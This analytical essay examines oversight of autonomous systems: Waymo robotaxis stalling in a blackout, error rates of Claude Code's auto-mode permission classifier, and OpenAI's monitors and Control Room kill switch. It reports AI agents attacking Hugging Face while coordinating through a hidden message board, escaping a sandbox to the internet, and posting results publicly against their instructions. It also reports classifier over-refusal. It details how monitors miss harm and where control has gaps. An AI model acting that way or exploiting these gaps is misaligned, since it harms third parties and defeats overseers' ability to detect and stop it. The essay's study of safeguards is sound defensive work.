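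Suppose the power fails while 800 cars are on the road, and each car needs a confirmation once every eight minutes of driving. The cars send 100 requests a minute and the workers clear 40, so 60 more cars are waiting after the first minute. If requests kept arriving at that rate, 600 cars would be waiting after ten minutes.

The queue grows more slowly than this because a waiting car sends no new requests. If Q cars are waiting, the other 800 − Q send (800 − Q)/8 requests a minute. The queue stops growing when the workers can keep up:

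(800 − Q) / 8 = 40, which gives Q = 480

| Minutes after the power fails | Cars waiting if requests stay at 100 a minute | Cars waiting in a fleet of 800 | Wait for a new request in that fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | 223 | 5.6 minutes |
| 10 | 600 | 342 | 8.6 minutes |
| 20 | 1,200 | 441 | 11.0 minutes |
| 30 | 1,800 | 469 | 11.7 minutes |

The fleet settles with 60 per cent of the cars standing still and answers taking 12 minutes instead of 30 seconds. Every car eventually gets its answer, which is consistent with Waymo's report that most of the long stops ended with the car driving on.

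The calculation for an ordinary day fails in a blackout because it treats the requests as independent, when one cause produces nearly all of them. A larger fleet only produces more requests. Human approval of AI agents has the same weakness. If a supplier redesigns its website overnight, every purchasing agent that meets the new page may ask its owner the same question in the morning.

With 50 workers, the company could answer all 100 requests a minute, but most of them would have nothing to do on other days. The existing 20 could also spend ten seconds on each request instead of 30, which would let them answer 120 a minute. That would eliminate the queue, but it might also eliminate most of the value of asking them, and a supervisor who watched only the length of the queue could not tell.

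If each car sends requests half as often, the number of waiting cars falls by two-thirds, from 480 to 160. If requests fall by 60 per cent, the workers can just keep up.

Since the requests share a cause, one decision could also answer many of them. Waymo has adopted a version of this. According to its filing, it can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. However, a mistake in the marking would affect every car in the region. For example, police officers were directing traffic by hand at some junctions that day, and a car that relies too heavily on the four-way-stop rule might misread their signals.

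### When stopping is unsafe

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that driverless cars generally stop and ask for help when they are unsure what to do. A former Waymo product manager told LightSource that the cars "took the safe option and pulled over", but LightSource noted that many had stopped in the middle of traffic. A stopped car can wait in a parking bay all night without bothering anyone, but at a junction it can hold up an ambulance.

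The danger also depends on the other cars, because stopping may be the best choice for each car and still leave the fleet as a whole in a dangerous state. GSMinfo reports that six Waymo cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if remote workers handle each car separately.

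A car could avoid some of this by asking for confirmation while it still has somewhere to pull over, and parking there if no answer comes. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, but only when it suspended the service. A preset rule could give that instruction automatically whenever the average wait for an answer exceeds, say, two minutes. The rule would work without staff, and the length of a queue is easy to measure. But it would have to take effect before traffic closes in around the cars, so it would sometimes take hundreds of taxis off the road for a burst of requests that was about to clear.

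Waymo instead added an alert that notifies the company when requests about dark signals suddenly rise, so that it can respond sooner. The alert would help if managers had been slow to notice the problem in December, but someone still has to receive it and decide what to do.

Whether a software agent can stop safely also depends on when it stops. An agent that halts after taking money from one account but before adding it to another leaves the customer worse off than if it had finished or never started.

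### Whether the cars asked too often

Arguably, the cars should have needed less confirmation during the blackout. They already had a sound rule for dark signals and had crossed thousands of intersections with them. Waymo says it is refining the checks to suit a larger fleet.

The best evidence of whether the cars needed help would be how often remote workers told them not to proceed, but Waymo has not published this figure. A refusal rate of one request in 10,000 would mean the checks prevented very little and blocked a lot of traffic, while a rate of one in 20 would mean the cars did need help. Most cars later drove on, but this doesn't show that they could have done so unaided, because a worker may have looked at the junction first. Waymo acknowledges in its filing that it isn't always possible to tell whether help was necessary without an expert review of each stop.

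The other reading is that stopping in unfamiliar conditions was the right default. On jammed streets full of confused drivers, software that moves on a wrong guess can kill someone. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) notes that a robotaxi from Cruise, a rival company, dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually shut down.

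Waymo's trouble with floods shows how hard it is to find the right level of caution. In May 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some drove into flooded roads in Texas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026), and it tightened the weather limits on its fleet. In November, its cars were stopping in flooded streets in San Francisco. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) described them as seemingly unable or unwilling to drive through the water. It isn't clear that the tighter limits caused those stops, but a company that makes its cars more cautious should expect them to stop more often when they don't need to.

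Koopman told Fortune that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. This explanation fits the evidence best and is compatible with both readings. Stopping to ask makes sense if the answer comes within 30 seconds, but a car that waits 12 minutes may do more harm than if it had crossed carefully. The company could see that the waits were getting longer, which an individual car could not, and it took almost an hour from the start of the surge to suspend the service.

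### What regulators asked for

At a regulatory conference in January 2026, Waymo cited trade secrets in refusing to say how many cars had stalled, as Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo released the totals three weeks later in its filing, where it also argued that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules to address.

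San Francisco disagreed and asked the commission to work with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to require emergency plans from every robotaxi company, with stricter requirements for larger fleets. The companies would have to consult local agencies, test their plans in joint exercises and, when a city asked, disclose the number, duration and location of stops. Location matters because 50 stopped cars around a hospital are much more dangerous than 50 scattered across the suburbs.

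Cyprus Mail quotes Koopman as saying that regulators should demand proof that robotaxi companies could handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations during a catastrophic failure. The DMV said it was already drafting standards for remote drivers.

### Later tests in 2026

In July 2026, another power failure in San Francisco affected traffic lights, and Waymo paused its service for an hour. The outage left nearly 7,000 customers without power, according to BYOViral Pulse's *Waymo says San Francisco service has resumed after one-hour pause* (2026), an automated summary of local news headlines. In December the figure had reached 130,000 (Fortune, 2025). The July outage was a weak test of Waymo's changes because it was much smaller and because a paused service puts less strain on the new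 software. The summary mentions no stranded cars, which may mean Waymo had learned to suspend the service sooner.

Waymo handled other events that year less well. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that Lurie contacted the state about Waymo cars that made traffic worse on the Fourth of July. On 18 November, Waymo paused its Bay Area service at about 11 am because of heavy rain. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes two cars that blocked traffic on flooded streets that day, and Engadget reports that cars were already stuck before the pause.

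Five days later, with more storms forecast, Waymo suspended the service at 4 am, before the worst of the weather. It said it wanted to keep the roads clear for emergency crews. This is probably the surest way to avoid stranded cars, and it caused fairly little disruption because the mayor had urged people to avoid unnecessary travel. But it depends on a forecast, and an earthquake would come without one. An earthquake could also cut off the mobile network, and the cars would then have to find a safe place to stop without remote help from staff.

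## Error rates of the automated permission check in Claude Code

Unlike Waymo, Claude's developer Anthropic has published figures on how well its approval checks work. The figures are for Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Claude Code used to ask the user before most of these actions. In 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, approves or refuses each action instead of the user. Auto mode became the default on most paid plans in August, and in October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

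### Habitual approval

Anthropic built auto mode because users were approving almost every permission request. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives the approval rate as 93 per cent, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives it as 97 per cent. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests.

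If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99.99 per cent of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether users are paying attention, somebody has to plant a dangerous request and count how many people refuse it.

Anthropic compared auto mode with human reviewers, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent) and allowed six that a person had refused. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

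These figures come from the product's vendor. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so developers guarding their own data might do better. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest. The decline fits Surapani and colleagues' warning about mechanical approval.

People seem to think harder about larger and rarer decisions. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, though perhaps often because the plan is poor rather than dangerous. This is weak but encouraging evidence that owners who renew an agent's lease once a month would review it carefully. An organisation could test this by planting an agent with an obviously bad log among the renewals.

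### How the check works

Most actions do not reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies any rules the user has written, such as one that always allows a particular test command. Auto mode suspends very broad user rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands run without review. Claude Code then lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, because version control makes the edits easy to review. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.

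The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the results of earlier actions, because a web page or file might contain planted instructions. A separate program scans those results and adds a warning for the agent if it finds something suspicious.

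The review has up to two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the model reviews the same input again, reasoning step by step before it gives a final answer. Anthropic tuned the filter to miss as little as possible and relies on the slower second stage to remove false positives.

The default rules block actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, trust unknown code or services, or bypass review on shared systems. In one incident inside Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is meant to stop such deletions, because the job might have belonged to someone else.

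A user can clear many of these blocks by naming the exact action. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, asking the agent to "force-push this branch" authorises it to overwrite the repository's history, but asking it to clean up the repository doesn't. A few rules are absolute, including the one against sending private data to outsiders.

After a refusal, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. A mistaken refusal therefore usually means one retry, which is much less disruptive than a revoked credential or a car stopped at a junction.

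### Measured error rates

Anthropic tested the check on three sets of actions in March.

| Test set | Size | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | False triggers | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions | 52 | Missed detections | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed detections | 1.8% | 5.7% |

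The slower stage removes about 95 per cent of the false triggers, but lets through more than twice as many harmful actions as the faster stage alone. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified a vague remark as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the commit history.

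The 17 per cent figure is uncertain because it represents about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards. It leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may also be more likely to miss.

Anthropic has since changed the classifier's default model and given it more information, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the check before and after some of these changes, and the share of attacks the check missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught. The August post gives no new false-trigger rate, so the 0.4 per cent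 figure is for an older version.

Other results in that post are weaker evidence. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded with the permission checks switched off, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

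An independent test, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), shows that a check that reads only commands can miss the harm they do. One of its examples is `make clean`, which usually deletes temporary files. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, and a sabotaged version could delete the source code. *Shall We Approve?* uses 102 dangerous tasks of this sort, each paired with a safe version that has the same request and command but a harmless tool. The six existing systems tested let the harm happen in 35.3 to 94.1 per cent of the dangerous tasks. One of the six was auto mode, but with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the result does not measure Anthropic's own version.

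Wu and colleagues' alternative runs each command in an isolated container, records what it does, and gives a summary to the model that approves or blocks the command. If the model blocks it, the system restores the earlier state. Harm happened in 7.8 per cent of the dangerous tasks, and the system blocked only 1.0 per cent of their safe counterparts. They found that approvers relying on text tended to block dangerous commands and their safe counterparts alike. Observing the effects reduced both kinds of error. The method works only for effects that stay inside the container, because it can't undo a payment or a change to a live website.

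### Why most refusals are false

Harmful actions are probably much rarer than the classifier's false-trigger rate of 0.4 per cent, so most of its refusals are probably wrong. Suppose an agent takes a million actions and 100 of them are harmful. With a miss rate of 17 per cent, the classifier catches 83 of the harmful actions. It also wrongly refuses 0.4 per cent of the other 999,900, or about 4,000, so only about 2 per cent of its refusals are correct.

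In the notation used earlier, if p is the share of actions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-trigger rate for harmless actions, the share of refusals that are correct is

p · d / (p · d + (1 − p) · f)

The result depends heavily on p:

| Harmful actions per million | Caught | Wrongly refused | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 4,000 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |
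| 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |

Anthropic has not published an estimate of p, and benchmarks of overreaching behaviour can't supply one. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), for example, counts how often agents fall into traps in 500 test scenarios, but ordinary work contains far fewer traps.

A check can be worth having even if most of its refusals are false. If 100 in every million actions are harmful, the check is worthwhile when a correct refusal prevents more than about 48 times the harm that a false one causes. It easily meets that threshold when a false refusal only causes a retry and a correct one saves a database. Meeting it would be much harder if each refusal revoked all the agent's credentials until a person restored them. An agent that needed 250 reviews a day would then wrongly lose its credentials about once a day.

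The rate per action also understates how many tasks are affected. If errors were independent, a session with 26 reviewed actions would have a 10 per cent chance of at least one false refusal. About 10 per cent of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a refusal. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is "doing real work", which may be true, but false refusals alone could produce the same figure. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the refusals were correct.

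*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) counts errors per task for a different design, in which a classifier selects an agent's permissions based on the task. A small specialised model left out at least one needed permission in 21 per cent of tasks, and Claude Haiku, a general-purpose model, did so in 11 per cent. These rates are more useful than a rate per action to an operator who wants to know how much work will fail.

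### Three refusals in a row

A single refusal is weak evidence of misbehaviour, so an interactive session pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the action.

False triggers within a task often have the same cause, so three in a row are more likely than they would be if the errors were independent. With independent errors, the chance for any three consecutive actions would be 0.004³, or about one in 16 million. By default, the classifier treats only the project folder and its linked repositories as trusted. If an agent needs to upload files to its company's own storage, the classifier may refuse because it has no information that the storage belongs to the company. The agent then tries another route to the same storage, and the classifier refuses again for the same reason. Repeated refusals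 for one destination usually mean the classifier lacks context, according to Anthropic's guide.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose 1 per cent of tasks involve a system the classifier doesn't recognise, and it wrongly refuses 30 per cent of the actions in them. In all other tasks it wrongly refuses 0.1 per cent. The average is still 0.4 per cent:

0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.004

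But the chance that three consecutive actions are all wrongly refused is now

0.01 × 0.30³ + 0.99 × 0.001³ ≈ 0.00027

That is about one in 3,700, over 4,000 times the rate calculated by assuming independent errors. If each task had 20 reviewed actions, the check's errors would bring the agent to the limit in about 31 per cent of unfamiliar tasks, or three in every 1,000 tasks overall. With independent errors, the overall rate would be about one in a million. The 30 per cent figure is invented, and the model is probably still too optimistic because it assumes that retries within an unfamiliar task are independent.

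The limit of 20 applies to all refusals in a session, however far apart they are. If 0.4 per cent of reviewed actions are falsely refused, a session with 5,000 of them will have about 20 false refusals on average. An agent that runs for days could therefore reach the limit without doing anything wrong.

### When nobody is there to answer

In an interactive session, reaching either limit produces a request that somebody has to answer, so the agent waits if the user has gone home. On 6 November 2026, Anthropic added a setting that refuses the action instead of waiting for a reply, so the agent can continue with other parts of the task.

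Many agents run from a script, with no one available to approve an action. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached a limit on refused actions. Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, describes a more lenient rule, under which the refused action is blocked but the agent keeps working. A series of false alarms therefore no longer ends an overnight run. However, the limit also no longer stops an unattended agent from trying one variation of a forbidden action after another.

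If each attempt had an independent 17 per cent chance of getting past the classifier, an agent stopped after three refusals in a row would get past it 43 per cent of the time, and an agent allowed ten attempts would get past it at least once 84 per cent of the time. The real gap is likely to be smaller, because a classifier that refuses an action once will probably refuse a close variation of it. It would still be safer for an unattended run to lose some of its permissions at the refusal limit, for example by continuing with read-only access.

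The classifier can also fail to return a decision. Anthropic's error guide lists overload, rate limits and timeouts among the causes. Auto mode then blocks any action that needs review, but the agent can still do other work, such as reading files. The classifier can fail while the agent is running normally because the two may use different models, and Anthropic's service tracks capacity separately for each model.

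In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now run the permission check. Claude Code ends an unattended run if ten responses in a row come back without a verdict, but not because of repeated refusals. There is a practical reason for this, since an agent that can't get anything approved has little left to do. However, repeated refusals are a stronger sign of misbehaviour than missing verdicts.

### Error rates in an emergency

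The 0.4 per cent rate is an average over ordinary work at Anthropic, so it would change with the mix of work even if the classifier stayed the same. The default rules block deploying software to live systems, changing DNS records or security certificates, switching features on or off for real users, and removing machines from a cluster. These actions are rare on most days, and an unrequested one is a good reason for suspicion, but engineers also take them to repair a failing service. During the AWS outage, for example, people had to correct DNS records by hand.

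Suppose such actions make up 0.5 per cent of an agent's ordinary work and the classifier wrongly refuses 40 per cent of them. If it refuses 0.2 per cent of everything else, the average is 0.4 per cent. In an emergency, repair work might rise to 20 per cent of the agent's actions. The false-trigger rate would then be

0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.002 ≈ 0.082

or about 8 per cent, a twentyfold increase. Even if harmful actions also became ten times as common, at 1,000 per million, only about 1 per cent of refusals would be correct.

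A test of another design suggests that these rates are sensitive to configuration. *Parallax* (2026) ran 50 legitimate development actions through two configurations of the same safeguards. The default configuration blocked none of them. It skipped the classifier for types of action that the classifier often misjudged, and sent them to a language model that considered the context. With the classifier active for every type of action, the safeguards blocked 18, though some of those blocks came from random variation in the language model and might not recur. The test did not simulate an emergency, but it shows that a low rate of wrongly blocking actions can depend on keeping certain types away from the classifier. Because 50 actions is a small sample, the true rate for the default configuration could be as high as about 6 per cent.

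People also write less specific requests under pressure. A message like "just get the site back up" doesn't specify an action, and auto mode treats general requests as insufficient authorisation for a risky step. An engineer who is present can clear many of these blocks by naming each change, though by default an approval covers only one action. If the engineer is asleep or dealing with another failure, the repair stops.

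Emergencies can also increase missed detections. The classifier normally enforces limits that a user sets in conversation, such as "don't deploy until I've checked". But Claude Code may shorten a long conversation to save space, which can remove the message containing the limit. Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee. A hurried remark that sounds like consent is also the kind of evidence that misled the classifier in the March tests.

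Operators can list their own systems as trusted before anything goes wrong, which should remove many of the repeated refusals. They could also allow specific repairs in advance, but that permission could be misused on ordinary days too, unless it came as a short lease that started only when independent monitoring confirmed an outage. To estimate the false-trigger rate, a team could take the commands its engineers used in past outages, run them through the classifier without executing them, and count the refusals. The test should use the original messages, including the vague ones, because rewriting them would make the classifier seem more accurate than it would have been during the outage.

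## OpenAI's Control Room and the incidents before it

Claude Code's permission check reviews an action before it happens, while OpenAI relies heavily on monitors that review what its research agents have already done. With this kind of review, the harm an agent can do depends on how long it takes to detect the problem and then stop the agent. In two incidents in 2026, one of these steps took far too long.

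From 11 to 13 July, agents in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI identified them as the likely source on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. According to Fortune (2026), the agents had worked together for months beforehand and left notes for one another on a message board that OpenAI's employees didn't know about. OpenAI said it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads". Diario TI's *OpenAI*, an October article on a Spanish-language technology site, adds that OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't active in the evaluations where the attack began. Those monitors therefore detected nothing in these evaluations. A bill that followed in Congress would require AI companies to be able to shut down their models, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted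 Lieu.

In September, an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet access. This time a monitor was running. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the monitor raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent's request, and that a person acknowledged it about three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert.

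OpenAI attributed the delay to confusion over whether the monitoring system should have stopped the job automatically. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* gives a slightly different account, in which the run didn't stop automatically as expected, staff were unsure whether it should stop, and somebody eventually ended it by hand. Either way, nearly all of the delay came after a person had seen the alert. Partly automatic safeguards carry this risk because people who believe a program will stop the job may wait for it to do so.

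OpenAI then paused training of its most powerful models for the second time in three months. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet.

### A monitor that pauses the session

OpenAI already had one monitor that could stop an agent before a person reviewed the problem. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company built it after trouble with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but it published them on the public site GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the results and used them in their own work.

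OpenAI paused internal access to the model and added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole, because a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to an outcome nobody would approve. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alert was false.

An agent that trips this monitor at midnight stays paused until somebody looks at it. A false alarm stops work for the rest of the night, which is tolerable for most research. The restart is the weaker part, because the user who decides on it wants the task finished. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command. A pause probably gets more attention than a routine request, but it would be safer if somebody outside the project had to approve the restart after a serious alert.

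OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, but gives no rate, and says it judged all the misses to be low severity. One miss was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on that machine. It did no damage because it timed out before running. That seems a generous reason to call the miss low severity, since the monitor could also miss a similar command that does run.

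OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. The company says this didn't weaken the safeguards, but its post gives no false-trigger rate for before or after the change. In Claude Code's classifier, the stage that removed most false triggers also let more harmful actions through.

### The 30-minute rule

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI extended its monitoring and told staff how to respond to serious alerts. Under the rule in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

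This puts the burden of proof on the people who want the job to continue. If they are still unsure after half an hour, the job should stop. But a person has to pause it, so if nobody answers the page, the agent keeps running.

Suppose the system raises 100 such alerts, of which ten are real and 90 are false. Staff clear 60 of the false ones in time and never clear a real one by mistake. They then pause 40 jobs, including all ten harmful ones. The table compares this with a variant in which the alert starts a timer that stops the job after 30 minutes unless a person has cleared the alert.

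| | Staff respond | Nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August rule | 40 jobs stop, 10 of them harmful | No jobs stop |
| A timer that stops the job after 30 minutes | 40 jobs stop, 10 of them harmful | 100 jobs stop, 10 of them harmful |

The timer makes no difference while staff are at work. When they are away, it stops all the harmful jobs but also 90 harmless ones. In effect, each alert makes the job's open-ended permission expire after 30 minutes, and only a person can renew it. OpenAI's August post doesn't describe such a timer.

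If the September alert had this highest priority, staff should have paused the run within half an hour, but they took about two and a half hours. The rule was about a month old at the time. Paging three teams at once may also lead each team to assume that another is dealing with the problem.

### Coverage and cost of the monitors

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the monitoring system's four layers. The first uses activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then examines suspicious cases, and an investigative agent looks more closely at what the reviewer flags. A further automated investigation can follow before the system alerts a person. For sensitive jobs, this last step compares the agent's transcript with network logs and other records, according to Diario TI.

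NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI tuned the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms at this stage. The later layers can dismiss those alarms without disturbing the agent or waking anyone. Serious misbehaviour is presumably rare, so without these layers most alerts would be false. Most refusals in Claude Code are probably false for the same reason.

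The system also sends the reviewer a random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes didn't flag, which allows a rough estimate of what the probes miss. If the later layers confirm three problems in the sample, there are probably about 60 in all the unflagged activity, because the sample is a twentieth of the total. With so few cases, the true number could plausibly be from 12 to 175. The estimate also leaves out any behaviour that the later layers can't recognise.

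OpenAI sends training runs for the most advanced models and internal use of Codex, its coding agent, directly to the AI reviewer, without using the probes first. The reviewer checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which would limit how long a problem can go unreviewed during a long turn.

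OpenAI now monitors models at least as capable as its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in every reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour), every evaluation and every environment with tools. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic and, according to Diario TI, most work by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the system as it stood in July. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), they estimated that about 75 to 94 per cent of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or any model at least as powerful was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI has since said that it patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards. METR had not evaluated that claim when CNA reported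 it in *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*.

The overall detection rate is the coverage multiplied by the share of harmful behaviour that the monitors detect in the traffic they review. If they detect 90 per cent of it, coverage of 75 to 94 per cent gives an overall rate of about 68 to 85 per cent. This assumes that harmful behaviour is equally common in monitored and unmonitored traffic.

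OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring inference (running a model to produce output) takes about 20 per cent as much compute as the inference itself, though the figure varies considerably between jobs. If OpenAI monitored half of its inference, this would add about 10 per cent to its total inference compute, but it has not disclosed the actual share. A spokesperson said the company won't pass the cost of monitoring on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

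The expected-value comparison earlier left out this running cost. If M is the cost of operating the detector for the same period, the tripwire pays when

p · d · L > f · C + M

For a lease, M is close to zero, because comparing a clock with an end time takes almost no computing power. A detector built from AI models costs money every day, even when nothing goes wrong. That gives a company a reason to monitor only the jobs it considers riskiest, as OpenAI did before July.

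### How Control Room stops a job

On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that can cut off any research job from the company's models. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. When a researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation, the job's code requests an identifier from Control Room. Any job that involves agents must also have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.
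2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to an inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has authorisation.
4. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination request with the identifier, and Control Room records the job as terminated.
5. The engines then refuse all further requests from that job.

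The refusal applies to every model and engine the job uses, while other jobs continue. In the terms used earlier, Control Room is the decision point and the inference engines are the enforcement points.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because there are only a few kinds of them, while many teams write the research code and change it constantly. A bug in a single experiment could cause a stop built into that code to fail. An agent also needs new model output for each decision, so cutting off the output stops it from deciding what to do next, whatever tools and credentials it has.

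The protection depends on research jobs using engines that carry out the check. CIOL reports that OpenAI continuously searches its systems for engines that don't, but that the company has published no independent assessment of whether it has closed every gap.

Refusal can take up to 35 seconds because the system stores recent responses from Control Room and reuses them for a short time. Checking at every request would create a great deal of traffic. If a job sent ten requests a second to one engine, a 35-second cache would reduce the engine's checks over that period from 350 to one.

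A stored approval works like a very short lease. If Control Room terminates a job just after an engine has stored an approval, the engine may keep accepting requests until that approval expires. OpenAI wants to reduce this delay to zero. It could have the engines check for approval on every request, which would add traffic, or have Control Room message them when it terminates a job. The second option would need a safeguard for messages that get lost, as notices could in the Andrew file system.

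An agent can still make many tool calls in 35 seconds. In Deochake's test of heartbeat credentials, five workers made 48 tool calls in about 12 seconds after he stopped their parent. Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA* reports that nearly 700 agents took part in the July attack. At the same rate per agent, 700 agents would make about 20,000 tool calls in 35 seconds.

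### Which alerts stop a job automatically

Control Room carries out stops ordered by an engineer or by the AI monitor that OpenAI runs alongside its frontier training jobs. Clubic reports that the monitor can stop a job without waiting for a person if the case is severe enough. Other alerts go to staff, who investigate and decide whether to stop the job.

The system therefore acts without staff only for the most severe alerts. Clubic, CIOL and Diario TI all say that the outcome depends on severity, but none gives the level at which an alert stops the job instead of only paging people. They also don't say whether the monitor can stop a job if staff leave a serious alert unanswered for 30 minutes. At least the people on duty need to know when the system will stop a job by itself, because uncertainty about what it would do delayed the stop in September.

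The two and a half hours in September can't be compared directly with Control Room's 35 seconds, because the first figure runs from the alert and includes the time people spent deciding, while the second starts only when Control Room receives the order. The more than 250-fold difference therefore doesn't measure how much faster Control Room is. The table applies Control Room to the September incident under different assumptions about the decision.

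| Version of events | Request to alert | Alert to decision | Decision to last output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 12 min | About 150 min, including the stop | – | About 162 min |
| Control Room, with the same indecision | 12 min | About 150 min | Up to 35 s | About 163 min |
| Control Room, with a decision after 30 minutes | 12 min | 30 min | Up to 35 s | About 43 min |
| Control Room, with an automatic order | 12 min | 0 min | Up to 35 s | About 13 min |

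Most of the improvement comes from making the decision faster. Once the monitor can trigger a stop by itself, detection takes up almost all the remaining time, and eliminating the 35 seconds would barely shorten the total.

In July the main problem was detection. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its current monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. Even if staff had then taken two and a half hours to act, as they did in September, they would have stopped the agents more than 27 hours before the breach.

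The replay is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the September alert, when the monitor caught a new incident as it happened. OpenAI had expanded the monitors in response to the replayed incident, and a detector should do well on a case its designers have already studied. OpenAI also ran the replay itself, without published outside validation.

### Limits of the stop

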